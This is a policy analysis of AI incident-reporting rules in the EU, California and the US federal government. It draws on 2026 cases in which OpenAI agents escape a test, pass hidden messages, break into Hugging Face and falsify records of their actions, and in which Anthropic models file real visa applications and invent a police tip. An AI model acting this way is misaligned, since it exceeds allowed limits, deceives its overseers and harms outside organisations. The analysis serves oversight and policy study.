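It is hard to say when Article 73 starts to matter, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but left Article 73's start date at August 2, 2026. The delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, as the law firm White & Case points out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

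But the Chapter III rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Until then, it is hard to identify anyone Article 73 binds. This reading isn't certain, because legislators could have postponed Article 73 by name and didn't.

The gap may also outlast those dates, because the amended Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2026 and never redesigned could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. None of this affects Article 55, which the Omnibus did not delay.

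### One event under both duties

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's systemic-risk model and starts selling it in January 2028, and a Belgian employer buys it. On March 1 the tool, acting without instructions, uses a stolen password to enter a Belgian clinic's computers. It copies thousands of applicants' medical histories and starts rejecting people with disabilities. The employer discovers this on March 6 and tells the firm the next day. On March 9 the firm tells the model's developer.

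| Deadline in 2028 | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 7 | Employer | Tell the software firm, then the Belgian authority |
| March 14 | Model developer | Send a first report to the AI Office, five days after learning of its model's part in a cyberattack |
| March 22 | Software firm | Report to the Belgian authority, 15 days after learning of the fundamental-rights breach |
| March 29 | Belgian authority | Take appropriate measures, if the firm's report arrived on March 22 |
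| April 11 | Model developer | Send an update, if it filed on March 14 and the incident is unresolved |
| June 19 | Model developer | Send the final report with the root cause, if it resolved the incident on April 20 |

The developer hears about the event last but has to file its report before the software firm does. The two reports also contain different evidence, because the firm knows how its tool used the medical records, while the developer can better explain why the model used the password. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, so its officials should be able to combine the two reports.

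Under the Omnibus, if one company had made both the model and the hiring tool, it would send its Article 73 report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the national authority. This rule has exceptions for several kinds of system, including those in critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

If the clinic's computers had rejected the password and the tool had gone back to sorting applications normally, neither company would have had to report anything. The model would still have made the same attempt, and the next clinic might have weaker security.

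### Confidentiality and enforcement

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain under the Act confidential, protecting trade secrets, source code, national security interests and investigations. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Neither reporting duty requires the authorities to publish the reports, so the public may learn less about an AI incident in Europe than about an equipment failure at an American nuclear plant.

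Confidentiality doesn't protect a developer from the AI Office. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. This provision is weaker than the FAA's promise to pilots because it doesn't stop the AI Office from using a report to start an investigation. The AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules. The FAA handed its reporting programme to NASA because it had the same two roles.

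The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a developer with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

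Penalties for breaching Article 73 vary by country because each sets its own. The Omnibus lets the AI Office fine providers of the high-risk systems it supervises for breaking any applicable part of the Act. The Office can also inspect these providers' premises in the EU, order them to keep their data, and impose daily penalties until they comply.

The AI Office has started to use its powers over models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office requested information from the two companies in October 2026 about agents that had broken into other organisations, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those break-ins, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

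Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Code applies to a model's "entire" lifecycle, including development before release. Signatories have therefore promised to report some events that the Act may not cover. If a court read the Act narrowly, the EU could lose its claim to reports about unreleased models.

### Warning other developers

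Neither duty requires a company or the AI Office to tell other developers what went wrong. The draft guidance has a one-line entry for an "Alert System", which appears to be for other market surveillance authorities, but gives no details. The Code recognises that developers may agree to share information about systemic risks, so sharing between them depends on voluntary exchanges such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

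The AI Office could do more without a new law. Article 78 doesn't prevent authorities from issuing warnings, so the office could remove a company's name and trade secrets from a report and send the lesson to every large developer. The Code requires signatories to take relevant information from the AI Office into account when they identify a model's risks, so they would have to consider the warning. But they wouldn't have to reply or show that they had fixed anything, as nuclear plants must after a Level 2 report from INPO.

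## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the reporting rules

During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to, and the attack injured no one. OpenAI reported it to the EU, but California officials decided their law didn't require a report. OpenAI's public accounts mention no confidential warning to other developers.

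### Who knew, and who was told

Most of the known dates come from two accounts that OpenAI published on August 26: a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had also reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

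| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or heard |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages | Apparently nobody at OpenAI yet |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw this and some of the messages |
| June 27 | A security alert led OpenAI staff to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff, who advised that it could continue |
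| July 5–6 | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI's security leaders; JFrog, which makes the software |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public and law enforcement |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
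| August 10 | California legislators held a hearing | Cal OES said the law had not required a report |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports | The public |

OpenAI staff had signs of trouble three times before the break-in. One team noticed important messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about them or understand what they meant. Bert Dunn's memo about Davis-Besse stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox in a similar way.

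The June decision is harder to explain. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the activity, even though they had already traced it to an evaluation and found that its agents were passing messages. The report doesn't explain why they gave this advice. It says that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary says they "should have".

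JFrog learned about the flaw in its software on July 6, the day after OpenAI took the compromised service offline. Security researchers have a long-established custom of telling a software maker about a flaw so the company can fix it, but AI developers have no similar custom for an agent that misbehaves. In September, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

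OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face, which was investigating the same event, confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

### California's threshold

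At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. A spokesperson later added that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that the breach didn't cause, so it could qualify only under the fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach under that category in July and concluded that the law arguably didn't apply.

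They were unsure about deception because the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but no public account then showed whether the agents had tried to hide it. The August 26 reports supplied better evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside report by the AI evaluation group METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, found that agents had looked into ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

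That looks like deception, and arguably deception of the developer, because OpenAI ran the test. But SB 53 covers deception only if the model is subverting its developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers, and a test scorer may not count as controls or monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena read the law's exclusion for evaluations as covering only tests meant to elicit the deception itself. Their reading fits the text better than the broader one in some accounts, such as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks, and nothing suggests that it was also meant to find out whether agents would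 attack a real company or falsify their records.

The condition that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law's definition. OpenAI's August statements could support either side. It called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", which sounds like a material increase in risk. But it also found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the danger came mostly from the conditions of the test.

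Cal OES was probably right on the evidence available on August 10. The falsified records make the question harder to decide, but they became public 16 days after Snow testified. The agency had to judge whether an event was deceptive before the investigation's finding of deception became public. Arnold and Llerena had warned about this difficulty.

A report to California might not have added much anyway. If the 15 days had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on August 4. By then OpenAI had published more than SB 53's short form requires. The state would have gained far more from a report on the events of late May, when there was still time to prevent the break-in, but those events were even further from meeting the definition.

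Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and he was running for Congress at the time.

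### OpenAI's report to the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, as Euractiv reported and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. The relevant duty is in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act.

The exact date of OpenAI's notice to the Commission is not public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article on an obscure website, cites a Commission official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public found out. If that is correct, OpenAI notified the Commission by July 21, within about a day of linking its agents to the attack. This would have been well within the Code of Practice's five-day limit, and before the Commission could fine OpenAI for not reporting.

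It's less clear that OpenAI had to send it. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, that the breach probably fell outside the Act, because the Act exempts testing before release and Article 55 applies only to models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

However, the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made it widely available on July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, written for a European trade group of small technology companies, argues that because Sol was on sale in Europe, OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Agents running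 on Sol took part in the breach, copying a small amount of private data from Hugging Face.

The testing exemption is also weaker than it looks. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch think the breach was reportable, and Sol's involvement makes that the better reading. If the unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone, it would have been much easier to argue that the Act didn't apply, even though Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm and the AI Office would have had as much reason to know about it.

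Even after the notice, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests in October about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Could a warning in May have helped?

OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it could have warned the other members in confidence. In its accounts of the breach, OpenAI says it told or worked with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside advisers, among others, and notified the owners of other affected services. It doesn't mention the Forum. It may have used that channel without saying so, because the exchange is confidential. But it describes sharing lessons only in public, through its blog, an August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference and the technical report. Other developers could have learned from these at the same time as everyone else.

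Suppose that OpenAI's staff discovered the unauthorised internet access on May 26 and that the company had been subject to the nuclear industry's deadlines. INPO's shortest deadline, six business days, would have required OpenAI to share a first record with other members by about June 3, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The NRC's 60-day deadline for a written report would have expired on July 25, after the attack was over.

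Other developers had reason to want the warning. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. A developer that heard in June about agents passing messages between supposedly isolated tests could have searched its own logs for the same behaviour and extended its monitoring to internal evaluations. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't used it on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

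A warning might not have led anyone to act. In late May the evidence was some odd messages and a few unauthorised connections during training, and no outside company had reported any damage. OpenAI's responders saw more serious evidence on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. A rival reading a brief summary might well have been no more alarmed. For the warning to be useful, someone would have had to work out what the same agents could do with better access and a harder task, as Dunn did for a reactor at full power.

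The Forum also wouldn't have reached Hugging Face, the company that most needed to know. Hugging Face isn't a member, and it isn't clear that members are free to pass a warning on. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used exposed Hugging Face user credentials as early as May 13. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, and it isn't clear that anyone there noticed it at the time. If someone had, a direct message to Hugging Face would have been more useful than a confidential report to five other AI developers.

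Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue has a business interest in openness, since his company makes its money from openly shared models, but his point also fits the events in this case.

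### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI's first disclosure left out so much that Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported several such appeals. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood on an outside assessment.

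Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more data. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

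OpenAI set the terms:

- The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later.
- The events during training in May were out of scope, as was the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI's investigation of the breach and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work.

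METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. Both facts count in the report's favour. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. By contrast, an NRC inspector doesn't have to worry that a critical report will end the agency's access to a plant.

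The limits on the investigation's scope mattered more than the redactions, because the investigators could not examine whether OpenAI responded properly to what its staff had seen in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". The investigators could explain in detail how the agents behaved, and they found evidence of deception that California officials didn't have at the hearing.

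OpenAI's own documents fill part of that gap. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a good reporting law would make a developer answer, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it told the companies affected. The August accounts cover all three, at least in outline. But the public still doesn't know who on the internal team saw the messages in May, whom they told, or why the June responders thought the evaluation could go on. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or see it before publication.

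California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power to get answers and has announced an investigation into the hack, but Mission Local's September article mentioned no findings or legal action. If Cal OES is right that the breach wasn't reportable, OpenAI didn't violate SB 53 by not reporting it, and Bonta would need another basis for a case, such as a failure to follow the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

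### Notices that took months

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack quickly once it had made the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Other events took much longer to become public.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 would have helped Australia much, because they require developers to report incidents to California and the EU, respectively.

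Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had occupied the German wiki for two months. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, though Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported this to the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had and would not say when. Both outlets seem to draw on the same remarks, in which the spokesperson warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood which event the spokesperson meant.

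In another case, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers made this public in September and accused the agents of looking for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks there and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the accusation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

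That same month OpenAI announced more cases and an internal framework for disclosing misbehaviour faster. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI found some of them only by searching old records after the Hugging Face breach, so the delays don't show how long it had known about each one. Either way, an outside organisation whose systems an agent had entered could not check for damage or close the security gap until someone told it.

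## Washington's October 2026 guidance on control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real form, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

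Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates this to July 18, when Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks on random webpages and carry them out. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but was not told to avoid filling in forms. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the webpage contained no description. The tip went to spam and nobody investigated it.

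Anthropic also found models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on data that others sell. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Three clocks

The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Hoefer argues that the episode has at least three relevant dates. The model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

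Most of the delay came before detection. If Anthropic noticed the tip on September 25 and told the police on October 5, it took 69 days to find the event and ten days to report it. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have brought the notice forward by a week but would not have shortened the 69 days, because such deadlines start only once a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that something happened. A company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still tell people months late. Quick detection also helps prevent repeats. If Anthropic had caught the visa application in May, it could have fixed the test before the other 19 went out in August.

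### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, a week after Anthropic's disclosure, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling events like these. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian networks. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

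Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the October 2026 document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on AI test environments. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said their models escaped tests and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

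Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, but they must serve to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

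A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

This definition is much wider than California's, which requires either harm or a particular kind of deception. If a coding agent deletes the log entries that show what it did, that is probably a control incident regardless of why it deleted them.

The word "implicit" is also important. The Philadelphia tip broke none of Anthropic's written instructions, at least on a literal reading, but any operator would expect a model not to invent evidence for the police. Without that word, a company could reduce its count of control incidents by writing fewer rules. A nuclear plant can't do this, because its operating limits are in its licence.

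"Significant" is vaguer because the agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. They list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company might record a false tip that went to spam as a control incident while another ignores it.

The NSA (2026) made the definition slightly less clear in its press release, which describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself doesn't require real-world impacts. A company that relied on the press release might not report an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring but never touched anyone else's systems.

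### Cybersecurity incidents and attackers

An event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, and violations of security policy.

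| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A model files real visa applications during a practice exercise | Probably | Probably not, since it used a public form |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A permission check blocks an agent's command to erase a company's code | No, but probably a near-miss | Possibly, since the definition includes imminent threats |
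| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a webpage tells an agent to leak files, and it does | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |

The last case is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructts where an AI system will read them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, and they do the same when someone has deliberately trained a model to misbehave on a hidden signal. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A developer might respond to prompt injection by filtering what its agents read, but that would not have helped with the visa applications.

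It can be hard to tell on the first day, though, whether an agent was instructed to act as it did. An engineer who finds that an agent has sent files to an unknown server may need weeks to learn whether a webpage told it to. Some events will also include both instructed and uninstructed actions. An attacker might tell an agent to copy a file, and the agent might then switch off its own monitoring without being asked. Companies would do better to report such an event early and classify it later, which is easier under voluntary guidance than under a law with penalties.

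### Preventing incidents and keeping evidence

The ten practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Several preparatory steps relate directly to the events of 2026. The agencies want companies to give agents clear instructions about a task's scope, keep them from communicating outside intended channels, and restrict their network access to a list of approved addresses where possible. They also tell companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws.

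A list of approved websites would probably have stopped the visa applications, since the model needed only the practice site. It would have been less useful in the Philadelphia test, which deliberately sent the model to random webpages. Anthropic would have had to block form submissions in that test or watch them as they happened.

Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face might have found one useful in July, when it detected an attack but did not know whose agents were responsible. The Philadelphia police would not have used one, since they had no reason to think an AI model had written the tip.

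Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies come close to doing this because their tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want senior executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that a hacking evaluation could continue after a security alert.

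After an incident, according to Hoefer, the guidance calls for companies to:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- find the root cause and write an after-action report
- strengthen their controls before the agents resume work.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, so an agent should not be able to edit the log that investigators rely on. These steps would also fill a gap in the state laws, which don't specify what evidence a developer must keep. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that deletes its logs after a month breaks no federal rule by ignoring it.

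### Where reports go, and what protects them

The three practices in the reporting stage are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for sending information about incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Developers can therefore tell these federal agencies about near-misses that California would not count.

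None of the three agencies regulates AI developers, so they are somewhat like NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model. A developer might reasonably wonder who else in the department would see a report it sent to NIST.

A developer that reports has limited legal protection. FOIA's Exemption 4 probably lets the agencies withhold a confidential report from the public, as the NRC does with INPO's reports, but it doesn't stop other officials from acting on the report or protect anything the company has published itself.

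Voluntary guidance can't offer companies much more protection. An agency can promise to waive its own penalties, as the FAA does for pilots, but NIST, the NSA and CISA have few penalties to waive. They also can't bind California's attorney general or a private plaintiff, so protecting a company from either would require a statute.

This matters most for candid reports, which, Hoefer points out, may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details could help another developer prevent the same failure, but they could equally help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that follows the guidance closely, with a full root cause analysis, may therefore create more legal risk for itself than one that files two vague paragraphs. GovAI has recommended extending reporting to near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports, but the second recommendation will be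 hard to carry out without some legal protection.

### The White House's demand

Hoefer reports that after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents with their models and promptly repair any damage. The task force held its first formal meeting a few days afterwards. It gave Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, the job of working out how laboratories should tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer describes the task force's scope as broader than the three agencies' scope, since it includes jailbreaks and other cases where a person makes a model misbehave.

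The word "must" appears to overstate the law behind it. A task force can't create a legal duty on its own, and Congress had not passed a general requirement for AI developers to report control incidents. The demand may still influence companies that want government contracts or fear export controls. Even a binding rule would have done little about the main delay in Philadelphia, because Anthropic could not have disclosed the tip before noticing it.

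The closest federal rule, required by the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is still unfinished. The act directs CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review on November 10. CISA had meanwhile expanded its incident form to collect details based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

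The finished rule would mainly produce reports from victims. A power company attacked by an AI agent might have to tell CISA what happened to its network, but it could not explain why the agent attacked or which of the developer's controls had failed. The rule probably would not cover the false tip or the visa applications.

Michael does not appear to have published a reporting process by early December. Separately, on November 2, NIST released *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop about AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It lists information sharing among the areas for future work, along with updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and dividing responsibility more clearly between developers, deployers and users. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called for "Congressional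 leadership to shore up our institutions" in his testimony to two House subcommittees, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026).

A process that rests only on executive decisions can also end quickly. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, had no basis in statute and no power to demand documents. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of American telecom companies.

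### Incident reporting in the federal bills

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would turn some of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill is based on a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the sponsors changed substantially in about seven weeks.

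| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above a revenue threshold | For incident reports, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Effect on state law | Blocks state rules on AI development in general | Blocks state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
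| Whistleblower protection | Yes, across the industry | None |

The FRONTIER Act borrows the term "critical safety incident" from the state laws but mostly drops the requirement for harm. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit such deception. Only a fourth kind of incident requires harm. A theft of weights would be reportable at once, which is a clear improvement on SB 53.

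What companies would have to report under the bill depends on what "loss of control" means. If it includes an agent escaping from a test, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about its agents' unauthorised internet access within 72 hours of discovering it in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If it means something more drastic, the bill would miss the same early signs as California's law. A blocked attempt to erase a company's code would probably not qualify under either definition, so reporting of such near-misses would still depend on the voluntary guidance.

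Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security through a confidential channel, which the public could also use. They would have to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, which is as little as California requires. The Under Secretary could ask for more through later regulations but could not subpoena records. The department could suspend a model's development or use for an initial 45 days if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Reports could inform that decision, but the possibility of suspension would also give developers a reason to describe incidents as mildly as possible.

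OpenAI has asked Congress for clear incident-reporting rules, mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. The trigger for notice is close to the agencies' definition of a control incident and doesn't require a finding of harm or deception. The proposal, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, specifies no recipient, deadline or terms of confidentiality. OpenAI would let states build a common baseline that Congress could later adopt, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Next Web objects that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. This is a fair concern about monitoring and testing, but sending a written notice would take a small company very little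 work.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would displace the incident rules in California, New York and Illinois, but it doesn't specify whether those rules would stay displaced if a court struck down the federal duties. The states could then be barred from requiring reports even though developers no longer had to report to the federal government. A sentence making the displacement depend on the federal duties remaining in force would prevent this.

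## Dividing AI reports between an industry body and government

When a nuclear plant reports a fault to INPO, INPO can issue recommendations that every other plant has to act on. AI developers don't yet have to act on events that other developers report, whether the reports go to the Frontier Model Forum voluntarily or to California or the EU under mandatory rules.

| Channel | Trigger | Recipient | Clock | Who sees the report | Protection | Required follow-up | Sanction |
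|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Plant events, including many small faults | INPO | 6 business days to 90 days | Members; the NRC sees some material | Confidential | All plants must act on Level 1 and 2 recommendations | Peer pressure, suspension, costlier insurance |
| NRC | Listed events, many of them harmless | NRC | 1 to 8 hours by telephone; 60 days in writing | The public | None from filing | The plant must give causes and corrective action | Fines, orders, shutdown |
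| NASA's ASRS | Any safety concern a person chooses to report | NASA | None; 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA; the public, without names | No FAA fine or suspension for qualifying violations | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Three categories of information, shared voluntarily | Other members | None | Members | Confidential, with limits on use | None described | None described |
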